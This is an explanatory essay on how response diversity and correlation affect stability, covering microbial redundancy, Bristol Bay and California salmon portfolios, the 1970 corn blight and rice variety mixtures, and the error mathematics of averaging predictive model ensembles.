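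The kind of disturbance matters too. Kunze and colleagues combined 134 experiments in which researchers disturbed a community once, for instance with pollution, drought or flooding, and compared it with an undisturbed one. Neither the dissimilarity nor the divergence of species' responses was significantly related to how well the community's total held up, but the species' average response was. In simulations with a temporary drop in temperature, higher response diversity was associated with greater stability when species did not compete, and the relationship weakened as competition increased.

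Kunze and colleagues explain that varied responses help when the climate fluctuates, but a single severe shock harms most species, so the community does best if they all resist it or recover quickly. Five species that all tolerate heat would keep the full 100 units in a heatwave, even with no response diversity.

The link with the average response is partly arithmetic, because the total is the sum of what each species contributes. The lack of a link with response diversity is more informative and counts against treating response diversity as general protection. Still, a community in which every species tolerates heat may have no protection against cold.

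It can be hard to tell whether a mixture benefits from varied responses or from greater average tolerance. Mason, Palmer and colleagues (2017), in *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, compared New Zealand's standard dairy pasture of ryegrass and white clover with an eight-species mixture that included deep-rooted plants such as lucerne and chicory. They fitted models to two or three years of harvests and ran them on climate records from 1980 to 2013. Predicted yearly growth had a lower CV in the eight-species mixture on every soil they considered. But that mixture was also more drought-tolerant on average, so a farmer might get much of the benefit from one or two deep-rooted plants.

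### Redundancy and insurance among microbes

Tang, Li and Lu (2026), in *The illusion of functional stability*, measured redundancy and response diversity separately in microbes from China's Yanjin River area. They took 52 samples from streams, reservoirs, sewers and two wastewater treatment plants, and built a "functional insurance index" in three steps:

1. They reconstructed 442 microbial genomes and measured how much each pair overlapped in genes for processing carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur. In each sample, they added up these overlaps, weighted by abundance, to get total redundancy.
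2. They sorted the microbes in each sample into clusters with similar genes. From RNA, which shows how active the genes are, they calculated each cluster's response diversity as 1 minus the average correlation between its members' activity.
3. They multiplied each cluster's average gene overlap by its response diversity to get the index.

A cluster with an overlap of 0.34 and a response diversity of 0.71 scores 0.24, while a cluster with a higher overlap of 0.45 but a response diversity of only 0.20 scores 0.09.

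| Habitat | Total redundancy | Functional insurance index |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Reservoirs | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Sewers | 2.78 | 0.15 |
| Municipal treatment plant | 1.99 | 0.15 |
| Industrial treatment plant | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Sewers had more than twice the redundancy of streams but a much lower insurance index. Across all habitats, 158 clusters had substantial gene overlap, and 72 of them had low response diversity. An engineer who counted only the microbes able to break down a pollutant could therefore overestimate how safe a sewage system is.

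The contrast between natural and engineered water is less clear than Tang and colleagues suggest. The industrial plant had the lowest redundancy, and after they adjusted for the number of species, redundancy was about the same everywhere. Clusters with low response diversity also tend to score low on the index because response diversity is one of the factors multiplied to calculate it.

Tang and colleagues also found that the index predicted concentrations of carbon dioxide and methane, whereas redundancy did not. Response diversity by itself also predicted carbon dioxide. These results are weak evidence about stability, because sewage contains more material to decompose and may release more of these gases whatever its microbes do. Correlated gene activity is also not the same as a shared response to a particular threat. A stronger test would expose stream and sewer communities to the same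 toxic spill and measure which kept working.

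## Salmon populations in Bristol Bay and California

Populations of a single species can also respond differently to the same weather. Sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, hatch in fresh water, grow up at sea and usually return to spawn where they hatched. This homing keeps neighbouring populations from interbreeding much, so each can adapt to its own stream or beach. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports detectable genetic differences between sockeye in streams less than a mile apart. Bristol Bay has several hundred such populations. The fishery depends on their total, so the arithmetic used for the total of many species in a community also applies to these populations.

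### One species with hundreds of populations

In *Biocomplexity and fisheries sustainability*, Hilborn, Quinn and colleagues (2003) describe how much these populations differ. Eggs develop more slowly in cold water, and the young need to emerge in spring, when there is food. Salmon in small, cold streams therefore spawn from late July to mid-August, while those in large rivers and lakes, which hold their heat longer, spawn from late August to October. Some populations use streams only 10 centimetres deep, where bears and shallow water favour small, slim fish. Others use lake beaches, where deep-bodied males do better. The young spend up to three years in fresh water and then one to four years at sea.

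A dry summer can keep fish out of the shallow streams but hardly affect their access to the beaches. Differences in age also spread the risk over time. Suppose a bad spring kills every young salmon that enters the sea that year. If all salmon returned after exactly two years, the fishery would have one season with no fish. If half returned after three years instead, it would have two seasons with half the usual number.

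Catches from the three main fishing districts show how much their relative importance changed over the twentieth century.

| Period | Naknek–Kvichak | Egegik | Nushagak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the century | Largest | Small | Close second |
| Middle of the century | Dominant | Roughly steady | Declined |
| After a change in the North Pacific climate in 1977 | Large | Often as large or larger | Small but steady |
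| 1990s and shortly after | Declined sharply | Declined | Largest in some years |

Egegik eventually produced more than 20 million fish in one year, which Hilborn and colleagues think nobody in the fishery could have imagined in the 1950s. If managers had protected only the most productive rivers of that time, they might have lost populations that later supported the fishery. The lakes and rivers had no dams, logging or mining, so the changes were probably natural. But according to Hilborn and colleagues, the evidence that local adaptation caused the different responses is circumstantial. They also attribute the fishery's success to favourable ocean conditions and to a rule that stops fishing when too few salmon are reaching the spawning grounds.

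### What a single uniform population would have done

Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated the benefit in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (2010). They used five decades of data, including fish counts, ages and return times, according to Scientific American. Nobody can observe a Bristol Bay with one uniform population, so they assumed that it would vary as much, relative to its mean, as the separate populations do on average. The actual total was 2.2 times less variable than that, so its CV was about 55% lower. Carlson and Satterthwaite, in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, cite a range of 41% to 77% from the same research.

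This is a modest gain for several hundred populations, since five independent populations of equal size would give about the same. Unequal sizes explain part of the shortfall, and shared ocean conditions probably explain much of the rest. An average correlation of 0.2 between populations would limit the gain to about 2.2-fold, however many populations there were.

The effect on fishing is much larger. Schindler and colleagues estimated that the fishery would have to close about ten times as often if it depended on a single uniform population. A 2.2-fold difference in variability can have this effect because it makes very small runs much more common. Suppose the average run is 100 units, run sizes follow a bell curve, and managers close the fishery when the run falls below 45. With a standard deviation of 25, the threshold is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the fishery closes in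 about 1.4% of years. With a standard deviation of 55, the threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, and the fishery closes in 16% of years, about eleven times as often.

The exact multiple depends on the threshold and on how common extreme years are. A bell curve may understate the number of crashes. Anderson (2015), in *Variance and extreme events in population ecology*, looked for unexpectedly extreme changes in hundreds of animal populations. Such changes were rare, but 87% were declines.

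Bristol Bay had a record catch in 2022, with around 1,500 boats taking part (Pulitzer Center, 2022). This shows that the fishery was still productive, but a record year is little evidence of stability, and by itself it raises the CV of the catch.

### California's rivers become more alike

Chinook, another species of Pacific salmon, spawn in California's Central Valley in four runs named after the seasons. Dams cut the winter and spring runs off from many of their spawning grounds, and five hatcheries now breed fall-run fish to make up for lost habitat. In 2008 regulators closed the ocean fishery that depends on these fish, for the first time in its 157 years.

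Carlson and Satterthwaite used records from 1957 to 2008 to measure how much having several rivers still stabilized the fall run. Their counts included wild and hatchery fish. The last column of the table gives the reduction in CV that equally large, independent rivers would produce.

| Rivers pooled | Average CV of one river | CV of the total | Reduction | Ideal reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
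| Five in the Sacramento basin | 71% | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| Four in the San Joaquin basin | 116% | 85% | 27% | 50% |
| All nine | 91% | 43% | 53% | 67% |

The 53% figure for all nine rivers overstates the benefit of pooling, because the small San Joaquin rivers are very erratic and raise the average in the second column. Adding them to the Sacramento rivers lowered the total's CV by only one percentage point, since they supplied about 6% of the fish. The main stem of the Sacramento alone had a CV of 50%, and the CV for all nine rivers pooled was only about 14% lower than that.

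The benefit also shrank over time. In the Sacramento basin, pooling the five rivers reduced the CV by 46% in the first 25 years of the record but by only 28% in the last 25. The number of rivers with salmon did not change, and their shares of the total became slightly more even, but the average correlation between them rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Five equally variable rivers would together be as steady as 2.6 independent rivers at the earlier correlation, but only as steady as about two at the later one.

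Satterthwaite and Carlson extended the record to 2010 in *Weakening portfolio effect strength in a hatchery-supplemented Chinook salmon population complex* and followed all nine rivers in overlapping ten-year periods. The average correlation rose from near 0.2 in the first period to near 0.7 in the last.

### How dams and hatcheries raise the correlation

Several changes can make populations rise and fall together without eliminating any of them:

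1. Dams remove some habitats and leave similar ones. In the Central Valley, the fall run spawns in the lower reaches of large rivers, so it lost less habitat than the runs that spawned elsewhere. The surviving fish have a narrower range of habits and face more similar conditions.
2. Hatcheries make the populations genetically alike. Central Valley hatcheries have a long history of exchanging fish, eggs and sperm, and geneticists can no longer distinguish the fall-run populations of different rivers.
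3. Trucks carry young hatchery fish past the rivers to the San Francisco estuary, because many would die on the way downstream. A drought in one river then matters less, but the trucked fish enter the ocean in much the same place and over a shorter period. If they find little food there, fish from every hatchery suffer.
4. Trucked fish often return to the wrong river, probably because they did not learn the route on the way out. Natural straying rates are typically 3% to 5%, but rates for trucked fish can reach 80%. A good year at one hatchery can therefore raise the numbers in several rivers, and the strays spread the same genes.

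InvestigateWest reports that young sockeye from Alaska's Bristol Bay go to sea over a period of months, while Sacramento Chinook all go within a few weeks.

Straying can lower the measured portfolio effect without making the total return less stable. Suppose two rivers have independent returns of equal average size, each with a CV of 40%. If 30% of each river's fish return to the other river instead, the correlation between the rivers rises from 0 to 0.72, and each river's CV falls to about 30% because each now receives a mixture of both groups. The total return still consists of the same fish, so its CV stays at 28% and the measured portfolio effect falls from 1.4 to 1.1.

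The Central Valley total became less steady, with its ten-year CV rising by about 0.004 a year, or roughly 20 percentage points over the whole record, mostly after the mid-1980s. Redistribution by straying cannot explain that rise by itself. Something must also have exposed the fish to the same risks, as trucking to one estuary does, or removed the genetic differences that made them respond differently.

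The timing of the rise in synchrony fits trucking well. Releases into the estuary increased more than sixfold in 1981, and most of those fish would have returned in 1983. Strays should make the most difference in the four rivers without hatcheries. The average correlation among those rivers rose from −0.04 in the ten-year periods ending by 1982 to 0.45 in those starting in 1984 or later. In the nearby Klamath–Trinity system, where hatcheries release nearly all their fish on site, synchrony did not rise at the same time. The two groups of salmon overlap at sea, which is evidence against an ocean-wide cause.

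The Klamath–Trinity system is an imperfect control, since its fish enter the ocean much further north and its records start only around 1980. Satterthwaite and Carlson also acknowledge that a shared collapse raises the measured correlation, so the crash of 2008–09 may be partly a cause of the high final value as well as a result of it. Poor ocean conditions were the main suspected cause of that crash, but trucking may have made it worse by leaving more of the fish dependent on ocean conditions at a single time.

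Regulators closed California's commercial salmon fishery again in 2023, 2024 and 2025. These closures are consistent with a weak portfolio, but the low salmon numbers could also reflect a lower average rather than greater variability.

### The Snake River

The Snake River basin in Oregon, Washington and Idaho has a similar history. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) found that more than 90% of the basin's threatened Chinook populations became more synchronized over 40 years. Hatchery production and the number of large dams increased over the same period. Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no general change in synchrony.

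In a simulation, Moore and colleagues found that the synchronization lowered the salmon's productivity relative to its variance and reduced the benefit of having more populations. This makes California look less like an isolated case. But the comparison is between two species in very different places. Hatcheries and dams also increased together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Does the size of the effect depend on the method?

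Comparing a total's CV with the average CV of its parts is fair only if a population varies by the same percentage whatever its size (z = 2 in the scaling law described earlier). When z is below 2, small populations vary by a larger percentage partly because they are small, so the comparison overstates how much diversity stabilizes the total.

*Ecological prophets* (Anderson, Cooper and colleagues, 2013) compared this usual method with one that accounts for population size, using 51 groups of salmon, moth and reef fish populations. The usual method gave a stronger portfolio effect in 84% of the groups, by up to sevenfold. For reef fish, whose z values ranged from 1.0 to 1.7, the usual method gave an average effect of 3.6, while the other gave 0.9, which means no benefit.

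In 17 of the 20 salmon groups, z did not differ significantly from 2, and in the four sockeye groups it ranged from 2.0 to 2.2. A departure from z = 2 therefore probably does not inflate the Bristol Bay estimate.

The alternative method also has a weakness, because it has to predict the variance of a population larger than any in the data. When Anderson and colleagues allowed the scaling relationship to curve, 13 of the 18 reef fish groups changed from showing a harmful effect of diversity to a beneficial one. A published portfolio effect for reef fish is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

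### Rebuilding a portfolio

Carlson and Satterthwaite recommend restoring the San Joaquin populations first. Rivers in different basins had an average correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.29 for rivers in the same basin, but the San Joaquin populations are too small to stabilize the combined returns much. If they grew until the two basins had equal returns, each with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 44%, and the correlation between the two totals were 0.3, the combined CV would be about 35%. Restoring habitat would probably take longer than building hatcheries, but new hatcheries could make the rivers even more alike.

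Hatcheries could also release more fish on site instead of trucking them. Fewer fish would stray, and conditions in each river would again affect how many survived. The average run would probably be smaller, since trucking is meant to keep more young fish alive. Hatcheries also steady the runs somewhat, because they release similar numbers of young even after few adults have spawned in the wild.

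Managers seldom know which populations will cope with future conditions. In simulations of salmon in a changing climate, Anderson found that protecting populations with a range of temperature tolerances kept the risk lowest. When those tolerances were unknown, protecting as many populations as possible worked best. But if climate change also shrank the habitat, the strategy that kept numbers steadiest in the short term could make the salmon less likely to persist.

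## Uniform crops, epidemics and variety mixtures

Unlike the hatcheries that accidentally made California's salmon populations more alike, plant breeders make crops alike on purpose, because farmers and food companies want plants that ripen together and suit the same machines. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about a seventh of the US corn (maize) crop because most of the crop shared one inherited trait, which nobody could have identified from the names on the seed bags.

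### One trait under many names

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. Seed companies plant the lines side by side and remove the pollen-producing tassels from one so that it cannot fertilise itself. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its seed parent. The Texas kind contains a gene that stops the plant from making viable pollen, and breeders crossed this cytoplasm into many lines. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 carried Texas cytoplasm.

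The same gene made plants unusually vulnerable to race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Until 1969 the blight had been a minor disease in the United States. Early in 1970, race T spread through Florida, Georgia and neighbouring states. Winds then carried its spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

Counting varieties would not have revealed how vulnerable US corn was to race T of the southern corn leaf blight fungus. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) lists how much of each US crop a few leading varieties covered in 1969. Two varieties made up 96% of the peas and nine made up 95% of the peanuts, while hybrids based on six main inbred lines covered 71% of the corn area. By that measure corn was near the middle of the list. But in the spring of 1970 the plant pathologist Art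 Hooker warned that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform", as Shike reports in *When the Corn Died*. The hybrids may have had plenty of response diversity to drought or frost but very little to race T. AI products with different names can likewise run on the same model, which computer scientists call "algorithmic monoculture".

In July 1970 forecasters expected 83.1 bushels of corn an acre, but farmers harvested 71.7, a shortfall of 14%. Some of that was due to drought in the western Corn Belt. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at 15%, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts it at about 16%, worth some $8 billion today. Shike's figure of 25% is hard to reconcile with the harvest. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with its expected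 yield and finds heavy losses in the southeast but normal or better yields in the north and west.

In response, breeders went back to normal cytoplasm and seed companies went back to pulling tassels. For 1971 they had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half the crop, and farmers in the worst-hit states planted a larger share of it. The problem was over by the 1972 planting season. Replacing the one trait the varieties shared had solved it, without any need for more varieties.

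### What one epidemic can prove

There is good evidence that the cytoplasm was to blame, some of it from before the epidemic. In 1967 a different fungal disease, yellow leaf blight, appeared in Wisconsin. According to the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), the plant pathologists Gayle Worf and Deane Arny planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant. When Worf advised seed producers in 1968 to use normal cytoplasm on vulnerable sites, the chief distributor of inbred seed asked him whether he knew what he was saying.

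A rough version of the same comparison took place in Indiana in 1970. The seed company Pioneer had a new hybrid that it had not yet converted to Texas cytoplasm, and one of its researchers gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres. The field stood out so much that farmers drove from all over to ask the father what he had done differently.

One epidemic is much weaker evidence of how risky uniform crops are in general, because nobody can observe the 1970 season with the same weather and a more varied crop. Bauer argues that the epidemic needed a susceptible host, a virulent fungus and warm, damp weather to become widespread. The 1971 season supports this. Much of the crop still had the susceptible Texas cytoplasm and the fungus was present earlier, but a cool, dry spell from mid-July held it back, and yields were the highest on record.

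Judging the risk of uniformity from 1970 also introduces selection bias. People study that year because the crop failed, and they rarely study a uniform crop that does well for thirty years. An estimate of the risk would have to count those crops too. *Blight is right* (2012), which attributes the 1970 loss to genetic uniformity, notes that the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 cut American corn yields more.

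Balint-Kurti and Pataky argue that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology and not a grievous error by breeders. This seems fair for the original decision, since breeders adopted the trait without knowing about its weakness. It is less convincing for the last two years before the epidemic, because Worf's warning, though about another disease, showed that one trait could make most of the crop vulnerable at once.

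About a million people died in the Irish potato famine of the 1840s after late blight, caused by a fungus-like organism, ruined the crop the poor depended on. The National Research Council lists the blight among epidemics that began when a disease reached a crop that had developed without exposure to it, although the famine is often presented as an example of the danger of uniformity. Genetic variety may not help much against such a disease. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but an imported blight still destroyed nearly all of them.

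More calories were lost in the 1970 epidemic than in the Irish famine, according to Sidik in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*, but Americans, unlike the Irish, had plenty of other food.

### A shock that grows with its host

An epidemic gets larger when there are more plants for it to infect, but a drought is equally severe whatever farmers have planted. If a drought cuts a sensitive variety's yield by 20%, it does so whether that variety covers a tenth of the land or all of it, so halving the variety's area halves the total loss.

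Suppose one infected plant would infect four others if all its neighbours were susceptible, and spores that land on resistant plants cause no infection. If a share p of the plants is susceptible, each infection causes 4p new ones, so a single infection leads to (4p)⁵ infections in the fifth generation.

| Share of plants susceptible | New infections caused by each infection | Infections in the fifth generation |
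|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 1,024 |
| 85% | 3.4 | 454 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20% | 0.8 | Less than 1 |

Halving the share of susceptible plants cuts infections in the fifth generation by 97%, and the outbreak dies out if the share is below 25%. A strain that could attack only one of ten equally common varieties would soon run out of hosts if each variety had a different weakness. But if nearly all of them share a weakness, as the corn hybrids did in 1970, a strain that exploits it spreads almost as it would in a single variety.

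The example exaggerates the benefit of a mixture in some situations. Infections stop multiplying once most of the susceptible plants are infected, so a mixture helps less in a very severe epidemic. It also helps less when most of the spores blow in from elsewhere. A farmer in Illinois who had planted a mixture in 1970 would still have received spores from the uniform fields to the south.

Pathogens also evolve. The National Research Council points out that in a field of one variety, a pest has to overcome only one set of defences. A mutant fungus has few plants to infect if it can attack a rare variety, but it can spread through a whole region if it can attack the most common one. When a resistant variety "breaks down", it is usually because the fungus has changed, not the plant, so a variety that performed well in the past can still be vulnerable to the new strain.

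In Loreau and de Mazancourt's formula for the variability of a total, the size of the environment's effect on each species stays the same while the correlation between species changes. Planting more of one host increases both the correlation and the size of the effect, because more of the fields fail together and the epidemic that reaches each of them is larger.

### Rows of rice in Yunnan

If this reasoning is right, mixing susceptible plants with resistant ones should protect the susceptible ones. Youyong Zhu and colleagues tested this with thousands of farmers in China's Yunnan province and published the results in *Nature* in 2000. The disease was rice blast, caused by a fungus whose strains specialise in particular varieties of rice. Farmers wanted to grow glutinous (sticky) rice, which sells well but is very susceptible to blast. Huangkenuo and Zinuo are two such varieties (Zhu, Chen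 and colleagues, 2001, *Current status and prospects of mixture planting for control of rice blast*).

The farmers planted one row of glutinous rice for every four rows of a more resistant hybrid. The experiment covered 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 in 1999, according to a press release carried by SeedQuest. Rice Today reports that blast was 94% less severe in the interplanted glutinous rice than in glutinous rice grown alone, and yields were 89% higher. Oregon State University's *Researchers Cite New Planting System to Fight Rice Disease* (2000) reports that losses in the hybrid also fell, by 25% in the first year and 55% in the second. Farmers who had been spraying fungicide three to eight times a year sprayed once in the first year and not at all in the second.

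The 89% gain applies only to the glutinous rice, which filled a fifth of the rows. In 1998 an interplanted hectare produced about 9 tons of hybrid rice and nearly 1 ton of glutinous rice. A small trial the year before raised farmers' yields by half a ton to a ton per hectare. That would be roughly 5% to 11% of a harvest that size, which is still a large gain for a change in planting pattern.

Some of the mixtures' benefit probably had nothing to do with disease. The glutinous plants are taller than the hybrid and may have caught more light between the shorter rows, according to ECHOcommunity. Farmers in Sichuan province tried the method in 2001, a drought year with little blast, and the mixed fields still yielded half a ton to a ton more per hectare than the hybrid alone. A rainstorm there flattened glutinous rice grown alone but not the glutinous rice in the mixtures.

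Chris Mundt, one of the researchers, thought the results improved in the second year because the method covered more land. This fits the theory, since fewer spores would arrive from neighbouring fields. But the weather also differed between the two years, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of area. Not every combination of varieties the researchers tried controlled blast.

### Smaller gains elsewhere

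The Yunnan plantings combined a very susceptible variety, a resistant partner and a common disease. Most mixtures raise yields by much less. In 2018 Borg and colleagues pooled trials of wheat mixtures and found an average yield gain of 3.5%, or 6.2% where disease was severe, according to a European Commission summary. An earlier meta-analysis of 26 papers on wheat and barley, also summarised by the Commission, found an average gain of at least 2.7%. Individual results ranged from a loss of 30% to a gain of 100%. Gains were larger when the varieties differed more in disease resistance, as expected if mixing works partly by slowing epidemics.

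As in the grassland experiments, a mixture may yield more than the average of its components but less than the best one. If two varieties yield 8 and 7 tons per hectare, a mixture that yields 3.5% more than their average produces about 7.8 tons.

Results for stability are less consistent. *Volatile-mediated plant interactions*, a 2025 paper, cites four studies in which mixtures had steadier yields and two that found little or no benefit. This may be partly because varieties of one crop are often too similar. *Cultivar mixtures increase stability and productivity over time* (2025) found that yields varied less when the varieties in a mixture responded differently to environmental changes, as the insurance hypothesis predicts.

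In a Swiss experiment, Stefan and colleagues grew eight wheat varieties alone and in pairs at several sites over several years (*Multi trait assessment of wheat variety mixtures performance and stability*, 2025). They measured yield and four traits related to grain quality. The pairs were generally better and steadier than single varieties, and the gain in steadiness was especially noticeable for grain quality, which matters to bakers. A German trial, reported in *Wheat variety mixtures enhance yield stability and result in pronounced overyielding* (2026), also found that mixtures had steadier yields, but only certain combinations produced large yield gains.

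*Neighbor Relatedness Contributes to Improvement in Grain Yields in Rice Cultivar Mixtures* (2025) reports that nobody can yet reliably pick those combinations in advance. In its rice experiments, closely related varieties could do better together than distantly related ones, which complicates the advice to mix varieties that are as different as possible.

A mixture can also help against one disease and not another. *Mix and manage* describes wheat trials in which mixtures had less blast on average but tended to have more leaf blight. In a 2025 model of cassava, *Optimizing crop varietal mixtures for viral disease management*, resistant plants could protect susceptible neighbours from brown streak disease but not from mosaic disease.

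### Why farmers stay with uniform crops

Uniform crops are easier to grow, harvest and sell. Yunnan's farmers cut their rice by hand, so they could keep the two kinds of grain apart, which is not easy with a combine harvester. Resistant varieties also tend to yield less without disease, as the cassava model assumes. Testing how well varieties grow together costs breeders more at first, according to *Rethinking variety testing to recognise mixing ability* (2026), because results vary with the site and with how farmers manage the crop.

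For an individual farmer, protection against rare epidemics may not outweigh these drawbacks. Suppose an epidemic cuts the yield of the variety that produces 8 tons alone by 15% and doesn't harm the mixture that produces 7.8. The single variety still has the higher average yield unless epidemics strike more often than about one year in six. This comparison leaves out both the extra work of growing a mixture and the value of avoiding a very bad year.

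The costs and benefits are different for a whole country. A farmer whose field produces fewer spores also protects the neighbours, who don't pay for it. Farmers also expect breeders to replace a variety that fails. Breeders in the United States supplied replacements within two years after 1970, but the National Research Council warns that many developing countries lack the breeding or seed programmes to do the same.

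Rice growers in Japan's Niigata prefecture have kept most of the advantages of a uniform crop while planting a mixture. Their best-known variety, Koshihikari, is prized for its taste but susceptible to blast, a fungal disease. Breeders developed a set of lines that are nearly identical to Koshihikari but carry different genes for blast resistance, and in 2005 growers planted a mixture of them on 94,000 hectares. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers monitor which strains of the fungus are present and adjust the proportions of seed to match. Shoppers see one kind of rice, but a strain of blast that can attack one line may not be able to attack the plants around it.

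## The mathematics of combining predictive models

An ensemble merges the outputs of several predictive models into one answer. Engineers build ensembles in the hope that the models will not all make the same mistake, much as rice growers plant a mixture of varieties in the hope that no single strain of blast can attack them all. When the models predict a number and the ensemble averages their predictions, its error follows almost the same arithmetic as the combined growth of the plants in a meadow.

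### Error and disagreement

Researchers often score a numerical prediction by its squared error, the square of its distance from the true value. In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that for any question

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their own mean.

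Suppose the true value is 10 and three models predict 8, 11 and 14. Their average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The models' individual squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their predictions differ from 11 by 3, 0 and 3, so the spread, measured as the average squared difference, is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 7 − 6 = 1, the squared error of the average prediction.

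The rule works because each member's error is the error of the average prediction plus the difference between that member's prediction and the average. These differences add up to zero, so when we square the errors and average them, the cross terms cancel. This leaves the squared error of the average prediction plus the spread, which is the mean of the squared differences. The spread is never negative, so the average prediction's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error. It can still be larger than the best member's, just as a mixture of plants can yield less than the best monoculture.

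If every prediction is raised by 5, the models predict 13, 16 and 19, and their average of 16 has a squared error of 36. The members' squared errors average 42, and the spread is still 6. The ensemble's squared error is 36 times larger than before, although the models disagree just as much. Visible disagreement therefore doesn't show that models err independently. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, likewise defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than mere spread among the estimates.

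The spread is still informative, because anyone can calculate it without knowing the true value. The members' average squared error is never smaller than the spread, so wide disagreement guarantees that at least some of them are far off. Agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, since a million identical networks agree perfectly and contain no more information than one. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for an ensemble of five small neural networks. At each step, they added the example on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 random candidates. The ensemble ended up more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

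### The same covariance, plus a bias

Krogh and Vedelsby's rule describes one set of predictions that the models have already made. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, worked out the error to expect before anyone has trained the models, averaged over the training data they might receive. For m models and a fixed true value, it is

expected squared error = bias² + variance/m + (1 − 1/m) × covariance.

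The bias is the distance between the true value and the ensemble's average prediction over all possible training sets. The variance is how much a typical model's prediction changes with its training data, and the covariance is how much two models' predictions change together, averaged over all pairs.

The last two terms come from the rule for the variance of a sum, which the first section applied to two plant species. They include a division by m² because the ensemble averages the predictions of m models. Suppose the bias is 1, the variance 4 and the covariance 1. The expected squared error is 5 for one model and 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 for five, and it approaches 2 as more models are added. Covariance between models keeps the ensemble's error from falling further, just as covariance between species keeps a meadow's total fluctuating.

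The ecologists' coefficient of variation has no counterpart to the bias, because a meadow has no correct yield. Predictions can be steady and still wrong, for example when every model guesses 5 too high.

Whether an ensemble can reduce bias depends on how much its members differ in kind. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) show in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that an ensemble is as biased as its members if they all come from the same family of models and differ only by chance in their training. The biases of different kinds of models can partly cancel. Wood and colleagues tested ensembles of decision trees on California house prices. A single tree limited in depth had an error of 0.47, and an average of thirty unrestricted trees had an error of 0.30. Bias accounted for almost all of the remaining error, so adding many more trees of the same kind would hardly have helped.

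### When disagreement makes a vote worse

These results apply to squared error and a simple average. Wood and colleagues extended them to many other ways of scoring predictions. Apart from any noise in the true values themselves, the formula is

expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity measures how much the members disagree with the combined answer. Each way of scoring requires its own method of combining. For probabilities scored by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the method is a rescaled geometric mean. It combines probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97 into about 0.90, whereas a simple average gives 0.835.

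More diversity lowers the error in this formula only if the other two terms stay the same. In a test on handwritten digits, an ensemble of small neural networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but less accurate, because its members were worse.

The formula does not hold for majority votes scored only as right or wrong. In *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (2005), Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo described diversity among models that output labels as poorly understood. Wood and colleagues later proved that the gain from combining such models always depends on the correct answers, so it cannot be calculated from the models' disagreement alone.

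Suppose three models answer ten yes-or-no questions and each gets six right, which makes 18 correct votes in total.

| How the correct votes fall | Votes against the majority | Questions the majority gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Three on each of 6 questions (identical models) | 0 | 6 |
| Two on each of 9 questions | 9 | 9 |
| Three on each of 4 questions, one on each of the other 6 | 6 | 4 |

Outvoting the dissenting model helps in the middle row, because every dissenting vote there is wrong. In the bottom row, where every dissenting vote is right, the group does worse than three identical models would. Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva named these cases "good" and "bad" diversity.

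If models make mistakes independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more accurate than a single model. But some questions mislead most models. If each of three independent models has a 40% chance of being right, their majority has a 35% chance, and adding more such models lowers that chance further.

### How many independent models is a group worth?

For averaged numbers, one figure can express the cost of correlation. Suppose n models are unbiased, each has a variance of σ², and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is σ² × [1 + (n−1)r]/n. If N independent models were averaged instead, the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

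N = n/[1 + (n−1)r].

If r is positive, N approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it. The same limit applies to species in a meadow when the correlation between them is constant.

| Number of models | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.3 | Effective number, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

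If the errors of a hundred models have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging the models reduces variance less than averaging two independent ones. Even this can overstate the benefit, because correlation ignores any constant error that all the models share. For example, adding 5 to every prediction shifts the average by 5 but leaves the effective number of independent models unchanged.

The formula also assumes equally good models. Suppose one model has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4. Even if they are independent, their simple average has a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the better model's. Giving the better model four fifths of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8. But if their correlation is 0.5, the best weight for the weaker model is zero. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that the ensemble should ignore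 it.

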